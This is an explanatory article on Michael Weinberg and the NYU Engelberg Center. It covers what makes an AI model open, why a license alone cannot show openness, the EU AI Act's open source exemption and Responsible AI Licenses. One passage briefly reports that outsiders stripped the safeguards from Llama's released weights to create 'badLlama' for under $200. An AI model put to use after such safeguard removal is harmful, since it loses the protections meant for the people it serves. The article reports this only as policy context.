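# Michael Weinberg and the NYU Engelberg Center on open AI models, open source definitions and responsible AI licenses

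## The Engelberg Center, Michael Weinberg and how open licenses work

The Engelberg Center on Innovation Law & Policy is a research center at New York University's School of Law. Its executive director, Michael Weinberg, is a lawyer who writes about open source software, open source hardware, open access to museum and library collections, and AI models that developers put online for anyone to download. Developers usually release these models with a license, which is a rightsholder's permission to do something that copyright or another right would otherwise forbid. In the AI debate, Weinberg is best known for arguing that a license alone cannot show that a model is open. The meaning of "open" matters because companies use the word for quite different releases and lawmakers have begun to write it into rules.

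In 1994, Alfred Engelberg, a patent lawyer known for his part in the law that opened the US market to generic drugs, committed to create and support the center. According to the Engelberg Center's *Our Mission*, its scholars study what motivates people to innovate and which laws and policies help or hinder them. In an interview with JIPEL, an NYU law journal, Weinberg compared the center to an embassy between the law school and the rest of the world. AI is one of several subjects the center works on. In 2026, people at the center commented publicly on AI and art, a Hollywood merger, the future of libraries and Indigenous control of data.

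Much of the center's output concerns copyright and how it limits what people can do with things they already have. Section 1201 of US copyright law, enacted in 1998, forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for a purpose that copyright law allows. A professor who wants to show film clips in class may first have to break the lock on a disc. Every three years, the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In *Unbalanced Interests* (2026), Weinberg counted 96 parties and more than 1,000 pages of filings in the round that ended in 2024. He found only 12 lawsuits meaningfully connected to the ban during the three years that the previous exemptions covered, and all 12 also included ordinary copyright claims. He concluded that the provision should be reformed or abolished. In a blog post, *Coming to Terms with § 1201* (2026), he estimated that the filings probably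 took more than 10,000 hours of work, though this is a rough guess because most participants do not log their time.

Ebooks raise a similar problem. *The Anti-Ownership Ebook Economy*, which Weinberg wrote with Lamdan, Schultz and a fourth author, asked why a reader who clicks "Buy Now" cannot then treat the ebook like a paper book, such as by sharing it. According to the Engelberg Center's *New White Paper Reveals Complex Dynamic Between Ebook Publishers And Platforms* (2023), the paper mainly found evidence that publishers and licensing platforms have formed partnerships that make owning a digital book nearly impossible. An open license uses the same legal instrument as these ebook licenses, but to expand what a reader can do rather than restrict it.

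A third example, dealing directly with AI, comes from the GLAM-E Lab, which works with galleries, libraries, archives and museums. The center runs the lab jointly with a University of Exeter center, according to the Museums Association's *AI scraper bots are disrupting online collections, report finds* (2025). In April 2025 the lab asked such institutions whether bots gathering AI training data were straining their websites. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, reported that 39 of 43 respondents had seen traffic rise, and that 27 of the 39 blamed AI training bots. He acknowledged that institutions with a problem were more likely to answer, so these figures cannot show how common the problem is across the sector. The report also noted that the bots did not appear to treat collections with legal restrictions differently, which matters for licensing because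 a license cannot stop a bot that does not check for one.

The Engelberg Center's *Michael Weinberg* profile also describes him as a long-time board member of the Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA) who oversees its certification project. Open source hardware means physical products whose designs are public, so that anyone can study, change, make and sell them. The profile mentions earlier jobs at the advocacy group Public Knowledge and as general counsel of Shapeways, a 3D printing company. His Engelberg Center and OSHWA roles are both current. FOSS Backstage's *Michael Weinberg* (2026), a speaker biography for a March 2026 conference, lists both, and OSHWA's *Team* page lists him on the board, with Thea Flowers as president.

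The certification program lets creators verify, free of charge, that their hardware meets a published definition of openness. *State of Open Source Hardware 2026* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that it covered 3,431 items from 74 countries by the end of September 2026. Weinberg therefore comes to AI models after a decade of deciding, item by item, what counts as open in a field where the answer is often unclear.

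Weinberg's writing on AI licenses appears on his personal site and represents his own views, not the center's. In one post, he writes in the first person about submitting a comment in 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that had asked the public about AI models with widely available weights. Open Future's *Mike Weinberg on open licensing* (2024) also attributes the comment to him and not to the center. He does use the blog to present reports that the center has published, such as the one on section 1201, but his argument about AI licenses isn't based on a center report.

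### How an open license works

Copyright attaches to software automatically when someone writes it, so anyone else needs permission to copy or use it. Weinberg therefore calls software "born closed". A company that sells proprietary software grants narrow permission, usually to paying customers. An open source author gives everyone permission to copy, change and pass on the code on stated conditions, and nobody has to ask or sign anything. Anyone who ignores the conditions is copying the code without permission, and the author can sue for infringement.

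A permissive license, such as the MIT license, lets people reuse code in almost any way, including in closed commercial products, as long as they keep the copyright notice and license text. A copyleft license also allows reuse, but anyone who distributes a modified version must release it under the same terms.

Open licenses rely on copyright, so they can restrict only what copyright protects. A dispute in early 2026 over chardet, a Python software library, illustrates this limit. The library was under the LGPL, a copyleft license. Its current maintainer wanted to move it to the MIT license and used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to write new code that did the same job. The original creator objected that this stripped the license from the project. The maintainer replied that the new version reproduced what the old code did without copying the code itself, and that copyright protects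 only the code.

Weinberg accepts the legal premise that copyright in software covers the code as written and leaves other people free to write their own code for the same function, though he did not try to settle the dispute. He cites *Google v. Oracle*, which is an imperfect authority for this point because the Supreme Court assumed that copyright covered the code at issue and ruled for Google on fair use grounds. The US copyright statute supports the premise more firmly, since it excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation from protection. Weinberg also thinks it would be a mistake to extend copyright to rescue open source licenses. If AI tools make it easy to rewrite a program without copying it, its license conditions will bind fewer people than open source authors have assumed.

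Weinberg is unsure how much that would matter in practice. Lawsuits over open source licenses are extremely rare, and people may follow the terms largely because their peers would disapprove if they did not. He points to hardware, where copyright does not cover many of the functional parts but the community mostly respects the licenses.

### The Open Source Definition

If every author wrote a license from scratch, users would need a lawyer to read each one. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, deals with this by maintaining the Open Source Definition (OSD), a list of ten criteria, and approving licenses that meet them. Users then know roughly what an approved license allows before reading it. The ideas behind the list came from the free software movement, as *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) recounts. The movement held that users should be free to run, copy,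 distribute, study, change and improve software, and "free" referred to this liberty rather than to price.

Several criteria require that people be able to redistribute the code and build new works from it. Criterion 2 requires the program to come with its source code, in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes.

Under criterion 5 of the definition, a license must not discriminate against any person or group. Under criterion 6, it must not restrict anyone from using the program in a specific field of endeavor, such as business or genetic research, the definition's own examples. An open source license can therefore set conditions on how people share the program, such as requiring them to pass it on under the same terms, but it cannot ban use by banks or for weapons research.

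Nobel and colleagues applied these criteria to the license of Llama 3.2, a model that Meta released in 2024. In their view, the license breached criterion 5 because it did not cover companies with more than 700 million monthly users. It also listed forbidden uses, which breaches criterion 6. Meta nonetheless called its models open source.

People who share their work under a license that excludes no field of endeavor sometimes learn only later what uses they have allowed. In 2019 IBM released a dataset of one million faces, taken from openly licensed photographs on Flickr, which researchers could use to train facial recognition systems. Many of the photographers were surprised. Weinberg recalls the episode in the GLAM-E Lab's report and asks, without answering, whether "open" means open to all or has limits, and whether people can consent to a use they did not foresee. By the logic of criterion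 6, facial recognition is a field like any other, and an author who wants to exclude it has to give up the open source label. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) deliberately include such exclusions by forbidding listed uses of a model.

### The parts of a model release

The OSD was made for software. A programmer writes source code, a compiler turns it into a program that runs, and one license can cover all of it. It is less obvious what the "source code" of an AI model would be. In its response to the NTIA, the OSI said that people generally agree that the OSD does not cover AI systems, because data, code and hardware together determine how such a system works.

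A developer who releases a model can publish any or all of the following parts.

| Part | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers that the model learned in training, which determine its output | Run the model on a machine of the user's choice, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples |
| Inference code: the software that loads the weights and turns an input into an output | Run the model as its developer does, and adapt it to other hardware or products |
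| Training code: the software and settings that produced the weights | See how the training worked, and repeat or change it, given data and enough computing power |
| Training data: the text, images or other material that the model learned from | Look for errors, bias or copied works, and train a new model from the start |
| Documentation: the developer's account of how the model works, how it was made and how it performed in tests | Judge what the model suits, and check the developer's claims |

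An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer releases. Nobel and colleagues argue that weights without data allow only tinkering. An engineer who has the weights of a general language model can fine-tune it to write lyrics in the style of Stephen Sondheim. To retrain it from scratch or change its basic design, the engineer also needs the training data, which can't be recovered from the weights because training compresses the data and loses information. They compare this to trying to work out a cake's ingredients and baking method from the finished cake, which nobody can do reliably.

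The same gap affects how people cooperate. Open source programmers improve a shared project by sending in changes, or they develop a separate copy of it (a "fork"). Nobel and colleagues think neither works properly for a model when only its weights are public, because an outsider cannot predict well enough what a proposed change will do, and a fine-tuned copy falls behind whenever the original developer trains a better version.

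"Tinkering" may be too weak a word, though. Nobel and colleagues themselves report that outsiders used Llama's weights to produce "badLlama", a version without the original's safeguards, and that a determined person can remove such safeguards for less than $200. That is a large change in what a model will do, and it took no training data. The data alone would not let everyone build a model either, since training a large one costs far more than most users can pay. Nobel and colleagues do establish that each part gives users a different power, so a developer can release one part and withhold another.

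Their reading of the Llama license also reveals two kinds of shortcoming. Meta could have fixed most of the breaches, including those of criteria 5 and 6, by editing the license alone. It could not have fixed the breach of criterion 2 that way, because new wording would not have released the training data. A developer can thus fall short by withholding parts of the model or by forbidding uses of the parts it publishes. The dispute over open AI models is about both what a developer must release before a model counts as open and what the license may forbid.

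## Why a license alone does not show that an AI model is open

An executive order of October 2023 required the US Commerce Department to report on powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. The department's NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024. The agency conceded in its request, as the R Street Institute noted, that "openness" had no clear definition or consensus. Weinberg sent a short comment the next month, arguing only that, at least for now, a license is not a good quick test of a model's openness.

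Funders already treat licenses as a proxy for openness. One might require grantees to release software under an OSI-approved license, or journal articles under a Creative Commons license, the usual kind for text and images. The funder then doesn't need to examine the work itself. Weinberg thinks this is reasonable if the licensed thing is relatively discrete, as a software repository or an article is, and if the licenses are mature and widely used. He did not explain why, but the reasons are easy to infer. When a work comes as one package, permission to use it covers everything that matters. Funders can also rely on a mature license because people have already argued over its terms.

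In 2024, open AI models had neither an agreed definition nor mature licenses. People disagreed about whether an open model needed public weights, code, training data or all of these, and about how each part should be licensed, if it needed a license at all. Weinberg concluded that a definition of open models should not let developers comply if they "just use this license". He accepted that agreed definitions and mature licenses might come one day. Until then, he wanted a more complex analysis, though he did not say what it should contain.

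### What copyright does not cover

Weinberg based this argument on hardware, which he thinks is more like AI models than software is. A hardware project can include the physical object, its design files, instructions and software, often stored in different places. Applicants therefore list three licenses on OSHWA's certification form, one each for the hardware, the documentation and any software.

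Copyright also treats these parts differently. Software is "born closed", but many functional parts of hardware are what Weinberg calls "born open", because copyright never covers them. Anyone may copy and sell a printer's mechanical parts without permission unless a patent applies, and he says patents rarely matter in open hardware. A license therefore has no effect on such parts. This was his main complaint about a license that the 3D printer company Prusa issued in 2025. He opposes extending copyright to strengthen open licenses, for hardware as well as software.

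Hardware licenses still reassure well-meaning users that nobody will sue them, and describe how the designer would like people to use the hardware. They may also impose duties, such as sharing modifications, but a court would not always enforce those duties.

Weinberg has not classified the parts of an AI model as born open or born closed. Code that people write is clearly born closed. Weights are harder to classify because a training process sets them, not a person, so copyright may not cover them. If it does not, users do not need the permission that a copyright license on the weights grants.

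### The Arduino Uno Q

In October 2025, for example, Arduino, which makes small programmable circuit boards, announced its acquisition by the chip company Qualcomm and a new board, the Uno Q, which it advertised as open source. It published the board's schematics and the Gerber files, which a factory uses to make the board, under a Creative Commons license that permits changes. Weinberg (2025) pointed out that nobody could use these files to modify the board, because Arduino had not released the editable designs behind them, although it had done so for earlier boards.

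OSHWA's definition of open source hardware requires design files in the preferred format for making changes. It excludes intermediate forms comparable to compiled code, and Gerber files are such a form. Weinberg judged that the release clearly failed to meet the definition, although someone who checked only the license would have passed it.

He found a second problem in the chips. The older Uno used another company's processor, and Arduino only had to name it because Arduino could not license a design it did not own. The Uno Q uses chips from Qualcomm, Arduino's new owner. Weinberg reasoned that the two companies could release those chip designs, and would therefore have to release them before OSHWA could certify the board. He has not applied this principle to training data, but it would help there by requiring a developer to release the data it has the right to share and identify the rest.

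Others judged the Uno Q more favorably. In *The Arduino Uno Q is a weird hybrid SBC*, the reviewer Jeff Geerling was happy to report that Arduino's boards were still open source, because the schematics and 3D models were online on launch day. Arduino's *You ask, we answer* (2025) cited the public Gerber files as evidence of the company's commitment to open source.

Arduino has since released more. In *Arduino continues to be open source*, on the company's forum, rickygai described opening a Uno Q board file in a free viewer that could not edit it. An Arduino employee believed that the file came from Cadence Allegro, a commercial design program. The electronics magazine Elektor later reported that Arduino had published the board's software, including parts of one application's code. Weinberg had criticized the company for describing that application as open source before its code was public.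 If the board file is in the format that Arduino's own engineers use, it may satisfy the definition's rule on design files, so part of Weinberg's verdict may be out of date. The design files had the same license all along, so anyone who checked only that license would have missed both the original gap and the later improvement.

### Replacing the license check with a review

Nobody owns the phrase "open source", so OSHWA cannot stop a company from using it loosely. But OSHWA does own a certification logo, and it can order a company to stop using the logo on hardware that does not meet the definition. Weinberg and Alicia Gibb launched the certification program for OSHWA in 2016, according to Hackaday's *Certification for Open Source Hardware Announced* (2016).

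In the conference talk *Lessons from 10 years of certifying open source hardware*, Weinberg (2025) described how OSHWA certifies products. A creator fills in a form, which takes about five minutes. A reviewer then checks the documentation and licenses and asks for anything missing. Successful applicants may use the logo and get an identification number that leads to their files through a public directory. OSHWA either certifies a product or doesn't, with no bronze or gold level.

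This takes more work than reading a license. OSHWA keeps it affordable by not hiring specialists. Its reviewers know open hardware, but they may know nothing about microcontrollers or musical instruments, so some incomplete designs get through. OSHWA learns of these when users try to build on them and complain. It then consults an expert and contacts the creator, who can supply the missing piece, give up the certification or argue that the piece isn't needed. OSHWA revokes a certification a couple of times a year, which Weinberg takes as a sign that the logo means something. He may be right, but he helps to run the program, and he gave no estimate of how many faulty entries go unreported.

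The program has also only partly succeeded in saving other institutions work. *HardwareX*, an academic journal, accepts the certification as proof that hardware is open, and OSHWA is considering it as the first step in a separate review of medical devices. Weinberg admitted that he did not yet have a long list of such users.

A similar program for AI models would probably catch fewer mistakes. A person who tries to modify a circuit board soon notices if a file is missing, but very few people could afford to retrain a large model to find out whether its published training data is complete. Reviewers could still confirm that the data, code and weights are online and that each has a suitable license, which would show more than a license check alone.

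### Whether the two conditions still fail

Open source AI has matured somewhat since 2024. When Weinberg wrote, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was still consulting on a definition of open source AI, as its *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* shows. The OSI published the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) that October, but it has not produced a consensus. In an OSI forum thread, *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, one participant objected that the definition's terms on training data leave a lot of room for bad-faith compliance.

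The other condition is as clearly unmet as it was in 2024. A developer can release a model's weights under the MIT license, which is about as mature as a license can be, and publish nothing else. The license's meaning would be clear, but users would still lack the training code and data, and more experience with licenses will not change that.

If everyone agreed that an open model is one with downloadable weights, the license would apply to a single set of files, and a familiar license on them would be a fair test of openness. Weinberg's argument therefore depends on a prior dispute about which parts of a model matter, which he does not try to settle.

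Tarkowski, who writes for Open Future, a European group that works on open licensing, agrees with Weinberg about AI but thinks he concedes too much about software. Tarkowski believes the openness of software has always depended partly on things outside the license, such as how people collaborate and which platforms they share on. The OSD partly supports this, since it requires source code, and a programmer can attach the MIT license to a compiled program without supplying any. The difference is probably that anyone who knows software can quickly see whether a repository contains the source code, while checking a model or a circuit board takes longer.

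### The need for a simple rule

A funder with thousands of grants cannot study every project, and a regulator needs a rule that developers can apply before they release anything. Checking a license takes little effort and gives a predictable result. Lawmakers also had little else to use when they wrote the EU's AI Act. An OSI employee who had earlier worked for the EU on the Act's open source exemption recalled, in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, that nobody then knew what open source AI meant.

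Weinberg's work on hardware suggests a reply, although he did not offer it in the NTIA comment. In April 2024 he proposed that US agencies expect hardware built with federal research grants to be open source by default, with an exception for researchers who plan to patent it. He wanted the government to draw on OSHWA's definition and noted that standards and certifications already existed. A funder could ask for a certificate, which is as easy to check as a license, and leave the inspection to the certifying body. For AI, someone would first have to set up such a body and give it a definition that people accept.

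A simpler approach is a checklist on which a developer or an outside reviewer records whether a model's weights, code, data and documentation are public, and under what terms. The checklist shows what outsiders can inspect. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models on how open their parts are, gives the example of LAION-5B, an image dataset whose publication let outsiders audit the training data of many major image models.

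A checklist does not set how many parts a developer must release for a model to count as open. In another OSI forum thread, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, one participant asked researchers who had compared models by component to add a final column showing whether each model passes or fails the OSAID. The participant worried that companies will call any degree of openness "open source", especially now that the AI Act rewards the label. A law that grants an exemption does need a yes or no answer, but a developer whose model fails can still learn from the checklist what to release next.

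The NTIA chose a simpler test than either of these. Its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) called a model open if the public could get its weights, whatever the license. It also described openness as a spectrum that depends on which other parts a developer releases and with what restrictions. The test makes sense for a report about risk because, under any license, the developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, see how they use them or stop them from removing the safeguards. The NTIA also noted that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce.

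After reading 332 comments, the agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open-weight models, but did not rule out a need for restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for concern and keep the ability to act. It did not adopt a license test or answer Weinberg's question about what should count as open for other purposes.

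### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models and waives some of these duties for open source models. Open Future wrote in April 2024 that the Act does exactly what Weinberg warned against, because it defines open source AI by the presence of a free license. This criticism is only partly fair, since the Act requires more than a license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights and other parameters, and information about the model's architecture and how to use it.

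The more serious criticism, made in Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024), is that the Act treats such models as highly transparent without requiring developers to publish their training data. Lawmakers apparently trusted developers to do so voluntarily, even though the developers of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral had disclosed almost nothing about theirs.

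The exemption is narrower than this criticism might suggest. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, it frees providers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Providers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content because, as the Commission acknowledged, an open license does not necessarily reveal much about the data. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

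How much the summaries reveal is open to dispute. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complained that under the EU's template researchers cannot tell whether a developer filtered its data for gender balance. In Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, researchers passed four of the five published summaries they assessed and failed the one for Microsoft's Phi. Five is a small sample, and developers who publish early are probably the most willing to disclose.

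The Commission also requires that the provider not make money from access to the model, and it isn't always possible to tell from the license whether the provider does. A company could release a model under generous terms but host it only on its own website, with advertising. The Commission would count that as monetization and deny the exemption. It would also usually deny the exemption if users had to provide personal data to get the model. Optional paid support is acceptable.

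Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argued in *Free, Open, and Untouchable* that providers declare themselves compliant and regulators cannot verify it. That may now be too strong, because under the guidelines the Commission could, from August 2, 2026, demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the exemption removes some of the paperwork that would make checking easier.

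Under the European Commission's guidelines, a license does not qualify as free and open source if it limits a model to research or noncommercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate license once a product has too many users. Llama 3.2's license would fail because it sets such a limit at 700 million monthly users. But the Commission does allow terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular groups. A license that forbids using a model to attack power grids could therefore qualify as free and open source under the AI Act while breaching criterion 6 of the OSD.

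## Responsible AI licenses and restrictions on use

A developer may want to publish a model's weights but forbid certain uses, such as predicting who will commit a crime. An open source license cannot do this because of criterion 6, but a Responsible AI License (RAIL) can. Researchers proposed such licenses in 2018, but they became common only after 2022, when BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under one. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the people behind BLOOM's license then noticed that Meta had put similar terms on several of its models, and decided that these licenses needed a naming system.

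*From RAIL to Open RAIL*, published by the Responsible AI Licenses initiative, which promotes the licenses, defines a RAIL license as one that forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the work on to impose at least the same restrictions. Such a license can otherwise be quite closed, for instance by allowing only research. An OpenRAIL license lets anyone use, change, share and sell the work without paying a fee, as long as they respect the list of forbidden uses and impose it on anyone they pass the work to.

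### How a RAIL license works

BLOOM's license grants broad copyright and patent permissions, except for the uses listed in an attachment. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) quotes BigScience's clause 1.d, which forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

Suppose a software company fine-tunes BLOOM to write social media posts and sells the result. The license allows this if the company binds its customers to the same use restrictions. One customer, a marketing agency, uses the model to write hundreds of insulting posts about a restaurant owner who competes with its client. The agency has breached clause 1.d, even though it never dealt with BigScience. It could not avoid the clause by training a smaller model on the first one's output, a technique called distillation, because the smaller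 model also counts as a derivative of BLOOM under the license.

But the restaurant owner can't enforce the clause. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) explains that enforcement is up to whoever owns the rights in the model, or someone they designate. The rights holder can sue for breach of contract, for infringement of copyright or another right, or for both. BigScience would first have to learn about the posts, show that they came from a model derived from BLOOM and identify the agency. The restaurant owner would probably do better to sue for defamation or harassment.

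Clause 1.d goes further than those laws, because "disparage" can cover criticism that is harsh but true. Read literally, the clause would forbid a newspaper to use BLOOM to draft a negative restaurant review.

Other clauses vary in how much they add to the law. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 types. Almost all the licenses had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. A ban on illegal uses forbids nothing new, though it means the licensor could also sue. Banning a lawful activity, such as developing weapons for a government, adds more because the license may be the only rule against it.

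Restrictions also accumulate as people combine models and code. McDuff and colleagues expected that a product made from parts under different RAIL licenses would have to follow the stricter set of restrictions. They also warned that a developer who builds on code under the GPL, a copyleft license, may not be able to use an OpenRAIL license.

Weinberg has described a similar problem with giving credit. In a July 2024 post on whether AI developers should credit the sources of their training data, he cited the lawyer Kate Downing's example of a software release with 15,385 pages of credits. He was skeptical about bringing that practice into AI. A list of forbidden uses is far shorter, but developers can also end up copying it without anyone reading it.

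### The case for restricting use

Contractor and colleagues, most of whom belonged to the RAIL initiative, argued for licenses by pointing to the weaknesses of the alternatives. Nobody can enforce companies' ethical guidelines. Legislators take years to act and often know little about AI. A worried developer can withhold a model, as OpenAI at first did with the full version of GPT-2, but then other researchers cannot check or build on it. A license lets the developer share the model while restricting some uses, and it requires no new law.

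McDuff and colleagues added in 2024 that developers know the limits of their models. A translation system that makes many mistakes may be fine for entertainment but dangerous for medical documents. Its developer can exclude medical use with one sentence in the license, but a legislature can hardly write a rule for every such system.

This example is at least as good an argument for a warning as for a ban. A hospital might use the system safely by testing it and having a professional translator check each document, but a flat ban would still prohibit that use. Some licenses allow for such cases by permitting medical advice under professional oversight. However, a careless user can ignore a warning without breaching the license.

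Supporters also suggest that developers will share more if they can restrict use, but the evidence for this is thin. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four researchers and developers who had released work under these licenses. One wanted to release the work openly but worried about how people would use it. Because all four had already chosen a responsible AI license, their answers help explain the licenses' appeal but can't show whether they would otherwise have kept their work private.

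### The conflict with open source

Medicine is a field of endeavor, so a license that forbids medical advice breaches criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition, and one breach is enough for a license to fail. The harassment clause is a less obvious breach, because harassment is conduct rather than a line of work.

RAIL's supporters accept that restrictions on use contradict the freedom to run software for any purpose. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues called the contradiction obvious and said they used the names RAIL and OpenRAIL to keep these licenses distinct from open source ones. Whether AI should follow the same rule as software is still disputed. Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, a panel proposal, asked whether the existing definition was adequate for AI and whether restrictions on use would conflict with any future one. *On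 the emerging landscape of open AI*, an essay on the same organization's site, asked whether giving up the most permissive licenses was necessary or worth it. It cited John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who had argued that restrictions on use are not effective.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) rejects RAIL licenses, which its licensing manager called nonfree and unethical in April 2026, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. The FSF also argued that the licenses are marketed as an answer to ethical problems but do not require anything really necessary. It thinks people who want software to reduce social injustice should oppose restrictions on its use, according to the summary reposted in wxie's *RAIL* (2026).

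The two camps disagree mainly about who should decide which uses are acceptable. Contractor and colleagues see it as an advantage that developers and people who supply data can each act on their own view of responsible use. The FSF holds that developers should not have that power over users, even for a good cause. RAIL's approach is difficult because reasonable people disagree about which uses are acceptable. A ban on warfare, a standard clause in the RAIL initiative's license generator, applies equally to an invading army and to the country defending itself. Under the FSF's principle, however, a developer can object to a particular use only by withholding the model.

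### The Prusa license and copyright in weights

Neither Weinberg nor the Engelberg Center appears to have taken a position on RAIL licenses, though the center has recorded a discussion that included one of their supporters. In September 2023 it recorded a Creative Commons panel, *Can AI Help Everyone Enjoy Culture as a Global Public Good*, with Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jernite later co-wrote the 2024 paper with McDuff.

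Weinberg came closest to addressing this subject in January 2026, when he criticized the Open Community License from the 3D printer company Prusa. Prusa had released design files for the frames of two printers under this license, which is meant to forbid nearly all commercial use and lets businesses modify printers only for internal use. Weinberg objected that a ban on commercial use contradicts the accepted definitions of open source software and hardware.

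An OpenRAIL license allows commercial use, so it is more permissive than Prusa's in that respect. Yet both fail criterion 6, because Prusa's restricts commerce and OpenRAIL restricts medicine, and these are fields of endeavor. Weinberg's objection implies that "OpenRAIL" is a misleading name, although he hasn't said so. He might object less to the restrictions themselves. When Prusa released a closed printer in 2024, Weinberg wrote that companies may abandon open source as long as they are clear about it.

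Weinberg's larger complaint was about parts that copyright does not protect. The license text applies only to intellectual property, but Prusa's examples included a fan shroud, a soldering iron and replacement parts. The license also gave owners permission to modify their printers, which they could already do without it. He thought the real damage was teaching people that they need permission to use things in the public domain.

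The same reasoning may apply to model weights, though Weinberg has not made this argument. If copyright covers weights, BigScience can sue anyone who copies BLOOM outside the terms of its license, including someone who found the files on another site and never saw the terms. If copyright does not cover them, and no patent applies, BigScience has to rely on contract, which generally binds only people who agreed to it. The marketing agency may have agreed when it bought the model, but a stranger who downloaded a leaked copy did not. Once someone shares the model without passing on the restrictions, BigScience could therefore be unable to enforce them against the people who receive it.

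The case for copyright is even weaker for distilled models. They may contain none of the original weights, and US copyright does not protect text that a machine produced without a human author.

Copyright clearly excludes functional parts such as fan shrouds, but its application to weights is unsettled. A defender of RAIL could therefore argue that a developer is entitled to claim a right that may exist. In a footnote about the digital design files for Prusa's parts, Weinberg wrote that copyright probably does not protect many such files, and he objected that the license favored broader rights where the law was ambiguous. A RAIL license on weights does the same. An MIT license on weights also assumes that there is something to license, but if that assumption is wrong, users are barely affected because the license imposes so few conditions.

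Responsible AI licenses would be much stronger if courts decided that copyright covers weights, but that decision would also help every company that wants to keep its weights proprietary. Weinberg opposes expanding copyright this way even to support open licenses, and the case for doing so to support restrictive ones looks weaker still.

### Licenses as social signals

A license can influence people even if no court would enforce it. For this reason, Weinberg's post on chardet described open hardware licenses as valued social signals. Contractor and colleagues similarly described a license as a strong signal that its owner takes ethics seriously, and they hoped licenses would help create norms.

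The comparison supports RAIL's defenders when it comes to some users. A company that makes medical software, for example, may read the clause on medical advice and choose another model to protect its reputation and avoid a dispute. The license also gives employees something to cite if they object to a project.

Social pressure is likely to work better for rules about sharing than for rules about use, because it helps much less with the people the clauses are most needed to stop. Open hardware makers depend on one another's goodwill, and a maker who sells a copied design without credit does so in public. Someone who uses a model for a harassment campaign has no standing among AI developers to lose and can run it on a private computer, where nobody will notice.

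The licenses' wording also raises doubts about what their drafters wanted. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, wondered how far the BigScience license was meant to express ethical concern and how far it was meant to help act against unethical uses. If the license is mainly meant to express concern, a statement in the model's documentation could serve much of the same purpose. Microsoft took roughly this approach with its Phi models, which it released under open source licenses, with guidance in which it asks users to consider high-risk uses carefully.

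### How many models use these licenses

McDuff and colleagues counted licenses on Hugging Face for both of their papers. RAIL's share of licensed models rose from 1% in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24.0% in January 2024. In the last count, RAIL covered 41,700 of 174,163 models, second to the Apache license, a permissive open source license, at 38.1%. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, so it was less common among the most popular models.

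The 2025 paper put RAIL at 12.1% and open source licenses at 61.5%. These must be shares of the nearly 650,000 models that had a license, because 61.5% of all 1.7 million models on the site would be more than 650,000. So the number of RAIL models had almost doubled, to about 78,000, while their share had halved.

In January 2024 there were about 43 RAIL models for every 100 under the Apache or MIT license. By 2025 there were about 20 for every 100 under open source licenses, even though the later paper treated any license with behavioral-use restrictions as RAIL. The counts used somewhat different categories, but the drop is too large for that to explain. McDuff and colleagues described adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of RAIL models but not of their share.

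Neither count measures how many developers chose to restrict use. Anyone who fine-tunes a RAIL model has to keep its restrictions, so one popular model can lead to thousands of RAIL-licensed models based on it. The image generator Stable Diffusion probably accounts for much of the early growth, since RAIL was most common among text-to-image models. The later fall may similarly reflect the popularity of models under open source licenses, such as Mistral's and Alibaba's Qwen.

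Some developers have changed their approach to use restrictions. Stable Diffusion moved from a license with restrictions to an open source one and back. The Chinese company DeepSeek put restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license. The US-based Allen Institute for AI removed the restrictions from its Dolma dataset, which allowed it to release the models trained on that data under the Apache license.

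Demand for restrictions continues. The RAIL initiative launched an online license generator in March 2024, and users had created 308 licenses with it by May 2025. But the most common choice was a research-only license, which is further from open source than OpenRAIL. The French government's center for digital regulation also prefers highly open models whose licenses prohibit unethical use.

### Whether users comply

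Nobody knows how often users obey these licenses. The 2025 paper on tracking them did not measure compliance, and concluded that tools for measuring it are "severely lacking". Software that scans code can find a RAIL-licensed component in a product, but it usually can't detect whether someone is using the product to harass people. Detecting violations is hardest for small research groups, which rarely have staff to look for them. As of 2025, the restrictions had not been tested in court.

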